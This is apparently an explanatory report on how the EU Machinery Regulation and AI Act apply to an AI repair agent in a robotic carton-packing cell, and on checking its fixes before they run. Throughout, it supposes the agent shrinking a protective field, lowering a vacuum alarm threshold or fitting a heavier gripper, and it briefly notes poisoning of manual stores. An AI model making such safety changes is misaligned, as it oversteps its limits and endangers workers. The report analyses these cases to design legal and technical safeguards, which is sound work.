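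Point (d) is awkwardly worded and could mean that the ban covers only settings that the machine or its operators generated. A later item in the same section repeats the rule with an extra comma, which makes it fairly clear that the modifications, not the settings, come from the machine or its operators. That item also requires the design to prevent these modifications, so an instruction in the agent's prompt to leave dangerous settings alone would hardly be enough.

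"Operator" here includes anyone who installs, adjusts, maintains, cleans or repairs the machine. A technician who types in a dangerous value on the agent's advice therefore breaks the same rule as an agent that writes the value itself.

The rule covers a setting whichever computer holds it. The carton cell's vacuum alarm threshold may be stored in the ordinary task program, but the rule still bans lowering it because that could let a carton slide off during a protective stop. The same section also requires that nothing the machine is holding may fall or be ejected. Fitting the heavier gripper is harder to classify because a gripper is neither a setting nor a rule. The change would more naturally count as a breach of another item, which requires protective devices to "remain fully effective or give a stop command". The scanner does command a stop, but too late to be fully effective.

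The word "could" causes the most trouble, because almost any setting on a moving arm could lead to a hazardous situation in some circumstances. A strict reading would therefore forbid nearly every parameter change. It seems more sensible to allow changes within the limits set in the risk assessment and forbid any that exceed them. But then the ban protects people only if the manufacturer found the right limits. An integrator who never worked out that 50 kilopascals holds the carton on during a protective stop would not have set a limit there.

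Annex III allows a design to fall short of a requirement that the state of the art can't fully meet, but the design must still come as close as possible. This exception would be a weak excuse here, since denying a program access to a setting is an old and simple technique.

### Shrinking the protective field

One of the six proposed fixes is to shrink the protective field so that people using the aisle stop the arm less often. Suppose the agent proposes reducing the radius of a circular field from 2.0 metres to 1.5. The field would cover 44% less floor, and many passers-by would no longer trigger it.

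The figures used earlier for the original gripper give a required separation distance of 1.97 metres for the cell. At 1.5 metres, a person who walks straight towards the arm triggers the stop too late. In the worst case, the arm is still moving at about 1.1 m/s when it hits the person's outstretched hand. This is more than four times the limit for reduced speed, and nearly twice the speed at which the arm with the heavier gripper would hit someone.

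The law clearly requires the control system to prevent this change, because the size of the field is a limit of a safety function and reducing it to 1.5 metres could lead to a hazardous situation. This applies whether the agent is a language model or a ten-line script. Records that show an empty aisle every night don't make the change permissible, because one person walking through would be enough to create the hazard. A supervisor's approval doesn't either, because the field would be just as short.

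In practice, the integrator would give the agent no way to write to the scanner's configuration. The agent could still recommend a different size to a safety engineer, as the camera system in the Fraunhofer study did.

Two related changes would be easier to justify. An agent could enlarge the field, which would slow the work but normally wouldn't endanger anyone. Or the integrator could validate a second configuration in advance, with a field of 1.5 metres and the arm limited to about 0.78 m/s. (This assumes that the brakes decelerate the arm at the same rate as before.) The safety controller would switch both values together, so the agent could never combine the small field with the high speed. The agent could then request the switch, because the manufacturer has foreseen it and the distance is sufficient. But the arm would run at roughly half speed, so this is a poor way to recover lost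 time unless people walk past constantly.

### Task, movement space and correction

Section 1.2.1 has further requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour or logic and varying levels of autonomy. The control system must not cause the machine to act "beyond its defined task and movement space". The movement space is fairly easy to enforce because the integrator can describe it as a volume and have the safety controller stop the arm at its edge.

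A task is harder to define. A trip to the tool station to change a suction cup is outside the carton robot's task if that task is "stack cartons on the pallet", but not if it is "keep the packing line running", which covers almost anything the robot might do. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, points out that users often decide what a robot does and where, and that these decisions change. New software or a new robot hand may also require wider limits. Mahler expects technical standards to settle the details. Until they do, an integrator would be wise to list each repair task and its movement space.

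The regulation also requires that it be possible "at all times" to correct the machine so that it stays inherently safe, but doesn't specify who makes the correction or how. Mahler takes the provision to require a way to interrupt or correct harmful actions, much like the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. For a parameter or a task program, the obvious method is to keep the last approved version and restore it. That doesn't work for hardware, because a technician at a screen can't take a heavy gripper off the arm. "At all times" presumably includes the middle of a repair, when the old suction cup is off and the new one isn't on yet.

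Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand. In the carton cell, the display that shows a repair is in progress could also show where the arm will move next.

### Records of what changed

Annex III contains three separate record-keeping duties, and they cover different things.

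| What the machine must record | How long | Which machines |
|---|---|---|
| Data on safety-related decisions made by software-based safety systems | One year after collection | Those with self-evolving behaviour or logic |
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload | All |
| Evidence of any intervention in the installed software, or change to it or its configuration | No period given | All |

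These records may still not show why a repair agent did something. If the agent lowers the vacuum threshold in the task program, the machine has to keep evidence that the configuration changed. But the agent isn't a safety system, so the one-year rule doesn't require anyone to record which manual it read or why it chose 25 kilopascals. After an accident, an investigator could find out what changed without learning that the number came from the manual for an older gripper.

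The one-year and five-year records exist only to show a national authority that the machine conforms, when the authority makes a reasoned request. This regulation gives an injured worker no right to them, although Mahler notes that other laws might require their disclosure.

### Protecting the software and the manuals

Section 1.1.9 requires protection against accidental and intentional corruption. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements, and protect them adequately. The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. Connecting another device to the machine, even a remote one, must not lead to a hazardous situation, so this rule covers an agent that reaches the cell over a network.

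For a retrieval system, the difficult question is whether the manuals are critical data. They probably are not if a technician reads them and decides what to do. But if the agent can copy a threshold from a manual straight into the controller, and that threshold keeps cartons on the gripper, then the manual is being used as a configuration file and deserves the same protection. Section 1.2.1 also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks by third parties where the risks call for it. Researchers have published a method for planting false text in document stores, so a manufacturer could hardly call such an attack unforeseeable.

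These are the best-developed of the new rules. IBF Solutions reports that the supporting standard, EN 50742, has reached its final draft. Some in the industry wanted the rules to start later, to coincide with the EU's separate cybersecurity law for digital products. The European Commission did not foresee a delay, according to the draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held in April.

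Official guidance on the other rules is coming more slowly. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an account of the Commission's forthcoming handbook, reports that on 5 November 2026 the expert group endorsed a chapter on section 1.1.9. The chapter also covers point (a) of section 1.2.1, on attacks, and point (f), on the five-year log, but not point (d), which bans hazardous changes to settings.

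### What counts as "self-evolving"?

The undefined phrase decides which machines must meet the requirements on task and movement space, correction, communication and one-year records. It also helps decide which products need an outside check. For most machinery, the manufacturer assesses its own product. Annex I, Part A lists six categories for which it must bring in a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for the work. Two of the six concern AI:

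- safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions;
- machinery with systems of this kind built in, if nobody has sold those systems separately, and then only for the systems themselves.

A *safety component* is a physical or digital part, including software, that is sold separately and intended to fulfil a safety function. A part qualifies only if its failure would endanger people and the machine could work without it or with an ordinary part in its place. A conventional laser scanner is a safety component covered by Part B of the same annex. The outside check is mandatory under Part A, but the scanner's manufacturer can avoid it by fully applying harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU has officially recognised for the purpose.

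The repair agent in the carton cell is not a safety component, because the definition depends on purpose and the agent's purpose is to keep the line running. The agent can make the scanner useless by fitting a heavier gripper and still fall outside both AI categories. But if the integrator assigned it to adjust the protective field, it would arguably help ensure a safety function, and Part A might apply.

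The disagreement over "self-evolving" is mainly about when the learning has to happen. The narrow reading covers only systems that keep changing once they are in service. Mahler reads the phrase this way, as another term for self-learning, and worries about learned behaviour that goes beyond the original risk assessment. The ordinary meaning of "evolving" and the regulation's mention of a learning phase both support the narrow reading.

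The broad reading comes from Intertek (2025), a testing company, which argues that a model counts if it learned its behaviour, even if its parameters never change after delivery. Most neural networks in machinery are frozen like this, so this reading would cover many more products. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems and would benefit, but its argument has some support in the text of the law. Recital 54 justifies outside checks by citing dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a frozen network can have all four.

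Recital 55 exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions", but it is unclear whether this covers a frozen network. Such a network can no longer learn, so it meets the first condition. It may not meet the second, because nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense.

Four cases show where the readings part.

| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
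|---|---|---|
| A frozen language model reads an updated manual and proposes a different fix | Probably not self-evolving | Self-evolving |
| The system stores a fix that worked and reuses it months later | Unclear | Self-evolving |
| The machine retrains its model overnight on the day's data | Self-evolving | Self-evolving |
| A trained, frozen planner chooses how to stack cartons and never touches a safety function | Not self-evolving | Self-evolving, but no outside check |

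Updating the manual changes the cell's behaviour but not the model. Someone outside the machine made the change, so it is hard to call this *self*-evolution. It is closer to a software update, and a manufacturer that expects new manuals should assess it as one.

The stored fix is a better candidate for "self-evolving behaviour". The cell tried something, recorded that it worked, and will behave differently next time, all without outside intervention. In practice, that is learning from experience, even if no model parameter has changed. Annex III leaves room for this reading because its requirements cover behaviour "or logic" and don't mention machine learning, whereas the two AI categories in Annex I do. A system that reuses its own fixes could therefore have to stay within a defined task and movement space without needing assessment by a notified body.

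Overnight retraining counts as self-evolving under either reading, even though the arm is parked while it happens. If the manufacturer retrains the model at its own premises, tests it and sends out a new version, this would probably count as an update under the narrow reading.

The planner needs no outside check, even on the broad reading of the law, because it doesn't ensure a safety function. This legal argument has the same weakness as the claim that AI outside the safety controller is harmless, because the planner could still choose a movement that the robot takes longer to stop.

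Official bodies haven't chosen between the readings. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) notes a "wide variety of positions" among the experts drafting the handbook's chapter on AI safety functions. By October, according to IBF Solutions, that draft still lacked full approval. The handbook won't be legally binding. The minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) record that binding interpretation is a matter for the Court of Justice.

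Few machines may need the outside check at first. At the same meeting, a representative of the European standards bodies said that few machines seem to use AI-based safety systems. For a repair agent like the one in the carton cell, the definition mostly affects how much the integrator has to define, record and explain, and the ban on hazardous changes applies whether or not the agent meets the definition.

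### When a fix is a substantial modification

A machine that changes enough after sale needs a new assessment. The regulation calls such a change a *substantial modification*, and the definition has four parts, all of which must be true:

1. Someone changes the machine by physical or digital means after it has gone on the market or into service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
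3. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. As a result, the machine needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

A recital exempts repair and maintenance that leave the machine compliant, so replacing a worn suction cup with an identical one is not a substantial modification.

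Shrinking the protective field to 1.5 metres clearly meets the first three conditions, at least if the integrator never planned it, but it is doubtful whether it meets the fourth. To keep the smaller field at full speed, the factory would have to add equipment, perhaps a locked gate connected to the safety controller, and that would make the change substantial. But the simplest remedy is to set the field back to 2.0 metres, which requires no new equipment. If that remedy is the one that counts, the agent has made an illegal change to a setting but not a substantial modification.

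The result is similar for the heavier gripper, since a larger field or a slower arm would make it safe again. The definition therefore misses several of the most dangerous fixes, so a factory can't assume a change is safe just because it isn't "substantial". By April 2026, the group drafting the handbook had met twice on substantial modification and reported slow progress, so agreement on the details may take a while.

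### Who is responsible?

Suppose the carton robot fits a longer gripper that reaches past the existing guards, so the cell needs a new light curtain connected to its safety controller. If the integrator didn't plan for this, it is a substantial modification. Article 18 treats the "natural or legal person" who carries out such a modification as the manufacturer, with a manufacturer's obligations. A robot is neither, so the obligations have to fall on a person or a company.

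If the factory installed the repair agent itself, it is the obvious party to hold responsible for the agent's changes, because it chose the agent, connected it and let it act. Connecting the agent may already have been a modification that needed assessing.

If the integrator supplied the agent, responsibility is less certain. An authority could reasonably hold that the factory carried out the modification because it was operating the machine, even though nobody there decided to fit the longer gripper or knew about it. The factory would answer that the integrator sold it a control system that allowed a hazardous change, which section 1.2.1 forbids. Both could be right, in which case the integrator would have breached its original duties and the factory would have acquired new ones.

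If the integrator had foreseen and assessed the longer gripper, fitting it would not be a substantial modification, and the integrator would remain responsible for its own assessment. This gives integrators a reason to foresee as few fixes as possible, because they are responsible for each one they plan for. Customers have the opposite interest and would benefit from asking for a list of planned fixes before they buy.

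Whoever becomes the manufacturer has to reassess the affected machine and declare on its "sole responsibility" that it conforms. If the change affects only one machine in a larger assembly, the duty covers only that machine. The assessment has to be complete before the machine goes back into service, so a robot that makes a substantial modification can't lawfully restart itself afterwards, even if the repair worked. The robot needs to recognise such a change and stop before making it, or be unable to make it.

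### What the 2026 amendment changed

The EU's AI Act has its own requirements for *high-risk* AI, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Under Article 6(1), AI in a product is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component, and the product law requires an outside check. Annex I lists these product laws in two sections. For those in Section A, the Act's requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For those in Section B, the requirements have to be written into the product law itself.

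The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B on 27 July 2026. Only a few articles of the AI Act still apply to high-risk AI in machinery:

- Article 6(1), which determines what is high-risk;
- Article 60a, a new provision under which member states can allow tests in real-world conditions;
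- Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws and set transitional rules.

Articles 57 to 59, on supervised trials known as regulatory sandboxes, will apply only once machinery law has absorbed the high-risk requirements.

The Commission must do this through *delegated acts*, detailed rules that it adopts under powers from the legislators. These must add the AI Act's main high-risk requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, along with the Act's duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They are to apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, if a manufacturer follows the official standards for the AI Act, its high-risk AI is presumed to meet the machinery rules too. Where no standards exist yet, Ahmadi and Haas (2026) advise manufacturers to base their risk assessments on the current state of the art.

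The legislators' stated reasons are that the two laws might overlap, that machinery is a specialised field, and that manufacturers need simpler rules. They also say that protection must stay consistent with the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the practical benefit is one conformity assessment instead of two. It describes the aim as reorganising the obligations rather than removing them, and says the result depends on what the delegated acts contain.

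The European Trade Union Confederation opposes the change. In an article in Social Europe, it describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, with no record of why. The confederation says parts of the machinery industry lobbied for lighter compliance in the name of competitiveness, and that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. It also argues that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't replace a missing one.

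The unions' argument about duplication is well supported. Mahler (2024) described a single assessment under machinery law, with the AI Act's requirements added to it, and the amendment's own recitals list several articles that let manufacturers combine the two. The unions' warning about a two-year gap is weaker, because the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in products had not yet started to apply, and the same amendment also postponed them to 2 August 2028 for the remaining Section A products. Workers have therefore lost a firm promise of future protection rather than existing protection. Whether they eventually get all of that protection depends on delegated acts the Commission has yet to adopt.

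The unions also fear a narrower definition of "safety component". The amended AI Act covers components that are intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers health and safety. A recital excludes AI meant solely for purposes such as automation or performance optimisation, and a repair agent fits that description quite well. But an agent that sets the wrong vacuum threshold does endanger people, so the second part of the definition could still include it. This may never matter for the carton cell, because unless the law requires an outside check, the agent isn't high-risk under Article 6(1), and the move to Section B changes almost nothing for it.

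### The United States

The United States has no equivalent of the CE mark for robot cells. Apart from rules on the approval of electrical equipment, federal law doesn't require a manufacturer to prove that a cell is safe before selling it, and no independent body has to examine AI that performs a safety function.

The main duties fall on the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. OSHA enforces this duty along with specific rules on matters such as machine guarding and lockout, but it has no standard specifically for robots. The national robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, is voluntary, although OSHA can use such standards as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard. A manufacturer may also be sued after an injury, and in many states it can defend itself by showing that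 someone substantially altered the machine after the sale.

If the carton cell were in Ohio and its agent shrank the protective field to 1.5 metres, the employer would be exposing workers to a hazard that the robot standard describes in detail. OSHA could cite the employer before an accident happened, but an inspector would have to visit and notice that the field should be 2.0 metres. In the European Union, the integrator should have made the change impossible before delivery.

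## Checking a change before it runs

The law forbids hazardous changes but gives no method for recognising them before they take effect. Some fixes are easy to check. For example, a protective field of 1.5 metres is too small for a cell that needs 1.97 metres. A rewritten pick program is harder to check because its safety depends on how the arm will handle cartons that have not arrived yet, and production is held up until the check is done.

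### What a check has to show

When engineers show that a machine meets a requirement, they show that its controller meets the requirement if certain assumptions hold. In the carton cell, the controller is the task program with its settings. One requirement might be that the arm drops no more than a certain share of the cartons. The assumptions cover everything the program doesn't decide, including the cartons, the people in the aisle, and the cell's own hardware, such as its suction cups and brakes.

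A fix can alter the controller, its surroundings or both. Adding retries to the pick program alters the controller. Fitting the heavier gripper leaves the program unchanged but makes the arm brake more slowly, so an assumption about the surroundings has changed. If a cup wears out and the system lowers the vacuum alarm threshold to compensate, both the controller and its surroundings have changed. In each case the old result is still logically correct, but it no longer applies to the cell.

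The time available for a new check depends on what the arm was doing. The low-vacuum fault stops the arm before it lifts, so nobody is in danger while a computer checks the change, and a ten-minute check would still be much quicker than the 81 minutes that plants in Siemens' survey needed to recover. If the arm is holding a carton on a leaking cup, there are only seconds to act. It should put the carton down, using a routine that engineers verified beforehand, before the computer checks a new plan.

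### Choosing from a list or writing something new

A robot avoids most of this problem if it chooses only among configurations that engineers verified in advance. *MROS* (Silva, Bozhinoski and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example of a robot choosing among preset configurations, but not of engineers verifying them. The mobile robot drove around a factory floor with 27 configurations, each of which set its maximum speeds and accelerations. Engineers gave each configuration expected scores for safety and energy use. When obstacles came closer or the battery ran down, the software picked a configuration whose scores met the current need and restarted the navigation program with it.

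The robot failed to meet its safety requirement 0.96% of the time, down from 2.5%, and completed 78.5% of its missions, up from 65.2%. "Safety" here is a measure of collision risk, and the scores were the engineers' expectations. Still, 27 configurations are few enough for someone to verify each one.

A similar list for the carton cell might combine two grippers, three speeds, two field sizes and up to three attempts per pick, which makes 36 configurations. Ten more settings with three values each would bring the total to over two million. A longer list also wouldn't help with faults that nobody foresaw, which are the reason for using a language model. A fix that the model composes in response to such a fault won't be on any list, so something other than the model has to check it before it runs.

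### The MAPE-K loop and its extra step

Software that adapts itself usually follows a pattern called MAPE-K, which IBM introduced in the early 2000s. In the carton cell it would work like this:

- **Monitor** collects the vacuum readings and the fault code.
- **Analyse** establishes whether something is wrong and looks for the cause, perhaps a worn cup.
- **Plan** produces a response, such as a pick program with retries.
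- **Execute** loads the program into the robot's controller.
- **Knowledge** is the store that all four steps share. It holds sensor records, diagnoses, models of the cell and the results of earlier fixes.

In the MAPE-K loop, even a bad plan goes to the robot's arm without a safety check. Baxter, van Acker and colleagues, in *Formal Architectural Patterns for Adaptive Robotic Software*, describe a version called MAPLE-K, which adds a Legitimate step between Plan and Execute. This step checks the plan against the safety requirements, then either passes it on or sends it back for another try. After a rejection, a system can also use a default plan that its engineers know to be safe.

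Baxter and colleagues allow a neural network to analyse and plan, but not to perform the safety check, because neural networks can't always be guaranteed to meet a requirement. They also allow another loop to adapt the Plan step, but nothing may adapt the Legitimate step, which performs the check. In the carton cell, the language model would therefore plan the change and conventional software would check it.

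A weakness of this separation is that the Legitimate step takes its facts from the shared store, including the Analyse step's diagnosis. If a language model has wrongly recorded that the cups are healthy, even a flawless check will approve a plan for healthy cups. This could happen often, given how poorly language models diagnosed faults in *FactoryBench*. MAPLE-K therefore has a second checker between the loop and the robot, which tests the assumptions again as the change runs.

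### What RoboSAPIENS has built

MAPLE-K comes from RoboSAPIENS, an EU-funded research project that Aarhus University coordinates. It began in January 2024 and runs for 36 months. According to *Reliable and safe autonomous robotic software adaptation*, its entry in the EU's CORDIS database of research projects, the project will demonstrate its methods up to technology readiness level 4 of 9, at which a technology works in a laboratory. Its four test cases are a robot that takes laptops apart, a group of warehouse robots, a research ship with a lengthened hull, and a cell where people and robots work together.

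Developers often draw the MAPE-K loop in a design and then lose it in the code. Baxter and colleagues address this with a method in which a developer describes the loop in a modelling language. Software translates the description into state machines with an exact mathematical meaning, and then into a model of the program's components and how they connect. Once the developer has specified which hardware runs each component, the software generates skeleton code. The skeleton of the Legitimate step waits for a plan, runs a check and reports the verdict. The method ensures that the check runs at the right moment, but its quality depends on the developers, who have to supply it.

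The loop ran on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot for teaching and research, with debris blocking part of its laser scanner. The Analyse step estimated which directions the robot could not see. The Plan step then found the shortest series of turns that would bring those directions into view, and the robot spun as it drove. It could still navigate in many cases of heavy blockage, though more slowly. Tests on the physical robot revealed two problems that the simulator had not. Sensor noise looked like brief blockages, so the robot spun unnecessarily, and the scanner's software made a blocked view hard to distinguish from an empty one. Both problems have straightforward remedies, but the second would be a serious fault in a scanner used to detect people.

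The disassembly robot at the Danish Technological Institute is the case closest to factory repair. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-jointed arm with an electric screwdriver and tools for unsnapping cases. It is meant to replace laptop screens and batteries, using movements learned from human demonstrations. When a screw won't come out, the project plans for the system to find the cause, propose a different tool or force, and test the proposal in simulation before acting.

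Some parts of this loop exist. The Danish Technological Institute's *Robots with AI-powered eyes give new life to used electronics* (2025) describes cameras that identify the laptop and its faults, and a work routine that continues if a screw is missing. Other researchers have verified some properties of the robot's adaptation software and tested its screw detector. None of these accounts describes the complete loop approving or rejecting a new plan on the physical arm, and in October 2025 the institute still said it was "working on" the robot.

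The other cases are at a similar stage. Fraunhofer IFF's *Reliable, Adaptable Robotics for Industry*, a press release from January 2026, reports first results from the cell that people share with a robot. The robot adjusts its speed as someone approaches, and the researchers try changes on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the cell, before making them in the real one. More testing with industrial partners was still to come. In August 2025, the loop was still only planned for the warehouse robot in *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025). *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025), co-written by the project's coordinator, sets out a research agenda to 2030 in which verification after a robot has adapted is still an open problem.

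### What each kind of check establishes

The Legitimate step can use several kinds of check, and a pass means something different in each.

| Method | How it works | What a pass establishes | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Software explores every state that a model of the system can reach | The model never breaks the requirement | Building the model, and memory for its states |
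| Probabilistic model checking | The same, with a probability attached to each step | The model breaks the requirement no more often than the limit allows | The same, plus measuring the probabilities |
| Simulation | A computer plays out chosen situations, including geometry and forces | Nothing failed in those situations, in the simulator | Building an accurate simulator, and computing time |
| Physical testing | The robot does the job | Nothing failed in those trials | Time, equipment and possible danger |

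A *state* is a complete snapshot of the model, such as "arm over the conveyor, no carton held, one attempt used". Model checking covers every state the model can reach, which no amount of simulation can do, but each new detail multiplies the number of states. Twenty yes-or-no conditions allow more than a million combinations, and thirty allow more than a billion, so engineers leave most of the physics out of the model.

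Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, connected several checking tools and tried the system on four robots. An engineer writes a requirement in structured English, and software turns it into a formal statement, runs the right tool and adds the result to the robot's safety argument.

The disassembly robot's software was checked for four properties: one component always supplies a camera image when another requests it, the planner can reach the step where it makes a plan, the planner never deadlocks, and it never gets caught in an endless internal loop. These checks are useful, but none concerns force, so the robot could pass all four and still crack a screen. A requirement for a painting robot addresses safety more directly. The robot charges its paint with high voltage, and a spark could start a fire, so its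 controller must set the voltage to zero when the power supply switches off.

The probabilistic example was a mail-delivery robot that starts with 20 units of charge and uses one per move. Its chance of running out of power had to stay below 0.5 at each of eight places away from the charger. The model had 643,972 states, and the program PRISM took 40 to 44 seconds to check each place on a modest computer, or about five and a half minutes in all. A limit of 0.5 would be far too high for anything dangerous, but the same calculation would work with a stricter limit.

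The human work takes longer, because an engineer needs 5 to 10 minutes to put each requirement into structured form. The tools can then repeat the check on a changed model without help, but someone has to supply that model. A fix for the carton cell would arrive as a program in the robot manufacturer's language and would have to be translated into a model. If the translation contained an error, the tools would check the wrong thing. Yan and colleagues also describe their models as relatively small.

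Some models cannot be searched exhaustively. For an underwater vehicle whose safety software works with real numbers, Yan and colleagues used a theorem prover, which derives a result by logical steps instead of visiting states.

Simulation covers much of what these models omit. In RobotStudio, for example, simulation showed that one release height left boxes stuck to the gripper. But each run tests only one sequence of events, and someone has to think of the sequences worth testing.

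### Retrying the pick

The rewritten pick program is a good candidate for probabilistic model checking. Suppose each attempt has three possible outcomes. The arm lifts the carton and holds it (probability 0.69), the cups fail to seal and the carton stays on the conveyor (0.30), or the arm lifts the carton and drops it (0.01). The new program retries only after a miss. Suppose also that the risk assessment allows at most 0.0135 drops per carton. (A real cell would have to do far better, but these figures keep the arithmetic easy to follow.)

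A second attempt happens only if the first one misses, so it adds 0.30 × 0.01 to the chance of a drop. A third adds 0.30² × 0.01. For n attempts:

P(drop) = 0.01 × (1 + 0.30 + 0.30² + … + 0.30ⁿ⁻¹)

| Attempts allowed | Carton dropped | Carton lifted | Carton left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.690 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.0130 | 0.897 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.0139 | 0.959 | 0.027 |

The check should approve a limit of two attempts and reject a limit of three, even though a third attempt would cut the share of cartons left for a person from 9% to 2.7%.

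Trial and error would take much longer to reach the same result. If the true rate is 0.0130, showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.0135 takes about 140,000 picks, or 16 days of nonstop operation at one pick every ten seconds. A model checker gives the answer at once because it calculates the probability instead of estimating it from trials.

Now suppose a cup is worn and half of all attempts miss. Two attempts then give 0.01 × (1 + 0.50) = 0.0150, which is over the limit. The approval was wrong, despite correct arithmetic, because it relied on a model of a gripper in better condition. Two attempts are acceptable only while the miss rate stays at or below 0.35.

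This is a likely error, because the system proposed retries in response to a low-vacuum fault, and a worn cup is one of the main causes of that fault. A miss rate from last month's records is therefore least reliable when the fault has occurred and someone needs to check the fix. The model also assumes that a second attempt has the same chances as the first. If the first attempt missed because the carton is dusty, the second may hold it just as badly. A drop rate of 0.02 on second attempts would be enough to raise the total to 0.0160.

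### Plans from a language model, with a guarantee

The pick program is small enough to check by hand. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, October 2026) describes an automatic check for plans that a language model writes.

The main test uses a simulated robot on a grid of up to 20 by 20 cells. The robot has to visit three goals in order and avoid an obstacle that patrols back and forth. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips to one side. The language model writes a short ordered list of rules. For example, one rule allows any move that hits no wall, brings the robot closer to the goal and can't slip into the obstacle's path. PRISM then calculates how the rules perform in the worst case.

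If the rules fail, the language model receives the situations where runs most often go wrong, the rule responsible and the risk of each possible move. It doesn't receive the right move, because the researchers want general rules rather than a patch for one square. Several of these exchanges run separately, each for up to seven rounds. A conventional program then tries small edits to the best results and selects one.

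The rules had to work on maps the language model had not seen, most of them larger than its examples. Rules written by Claude Haiku 5.5 passed on 91% of maps with random obstacles and 89% of maps with a regular layout. The best competing method, a neural network that learned by trial and error, passed on 77% and 60%. Haiku's first drafts passed on only 76% and 43%. Checking and revision therefore accounted for much of the success. Rules written by two other language models passed on between 68% and 94% of maps. On long games of Pac-Man, where the limit was very close to the best possible result, no method passed.

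The timings matter most for a factory. Checking a stored list of rules on a new map took a median of 2.7 seconds, and producing a new list took 808 seconds (about 13 minutes). The system therefore keeps its current rules if they pass, looks for another stored list if they don't, and writes a new one only when no stored list passes. If that fails too, the system doesn't run. With three stored lists, it handled about 85% of the tasks in hand-picked sequences and 95% in random ones without writing a new list.

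A carton cell could work the same way, with a library of fixes that can be checked in seconds and a slower process for unfamiliar faults. Siemens puts the cost of downtime in fast-moving consumer goods at $36,000 an hour, so an 808-second wait would cost about $8,000 if the whole plant stood still. The delay puts nobody in danger while the arm is stopped and empty.

This design also reduces the need to trust the language model. A bad list of rules wastes time, but it fails the check, so the system never runs it. People still have to trust the model of the world, and Arya and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only if their models are exact. The researchers also wrote the vocabulary for the rules by hand, including the term for a risky move, and it accounted for a good part of the advantage over one competing method.

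The guarantees are also weak by industrial standards. An approved plan only had to avoid the obstacle with probability at least 0.7 on each leg of the journey, so it could have up to a 30% chance of colliding on each leg. Stricter limits are possible in principle, but the Pac-Man result suggests that plans fail more often as the limit approaches what is achievable.

### Tests that would notice nothing

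Passing a physical or simulated test is weak evidence that a fix works unless a bad fix would have failed. Software engineers measure how well their tests detect faults with *mutation analysis*, in which they damage a program on purpose and count how many damaged versions fail the tests.

*UAMTERS* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to neural networks in three robots, including the network that finds screws for the disassembly robot. The researchers made 54 damaged versions of this screw detector by randomly switching off parts of it as it ran. The Danish Technological Institute supplied two sets of test images, 25 in standard lighting and 125 that were too dark or too bright. The first measure counted a version as caught if it reliably missed, in at least one image, a screw that the original had found. The standard images caught none of the 54 versions this way, and the dark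 and bright images caught all of them. The second measure looked for false detections, meaning objects that a damaged version reported and the original had not. On this measure, the standard images caught 11 versions and the dark and bright images caught 43.

The contrast is smaller than it looks. The second set is five times larger, which gave the damaged detectors more chances to miss a screw, and on average they missed only 0.6% of the screws in it. Even so, a Legitimate step that used the 25 standard images and checked only for missed screws would have approved every damaged detector.

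An integrator could use the same method on the carton cell. Before relying on a set of tests for new fixes, it could deliberately lower the vacuum threshold in a closed-off area to 25 kilopascals, the value from the wrong manual. The set should include the hard-braking test with a 12 kg weight, because that test would reveal the change and a day of normal picking would not.

### Three million hours

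Even good tests can't demonstrate a very low failure rate in a reasonable time. Suppose dangerous failures occur at random at a rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million per hour, the upper limit for a protective stop at PL d, a test has to be long enough that a machine with exactly that rate would get through it only 5% of the time:

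e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / 10⁻⁶ = 3 million hours

The required 3 million hours without a dangerous failure would take one cell 342 years. If one dangerous failure occurs in that time, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. A thousand cells could collect 3 million hours in about four months, but their hours can be added together only if the cells stay identical.

Self-repair makes the problem much worse. The carton robot in the earlier example clears 18 faults a month, so it runs for about 40 hours between fixes. If each fix creates an untested machine, 40 hours without a failure is only enough evidence to claim that dangerous failures happen less often than once every 13 hours.

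Simulated hours are quicker to accumulate, since a simulator may run much faster than real time on many computers at once. They would measure how often the cell fails in the simulator, so if the simulator doesn't model worn cups, even 3 million hours would include no failures from them.

### Reusing proofs and evidence

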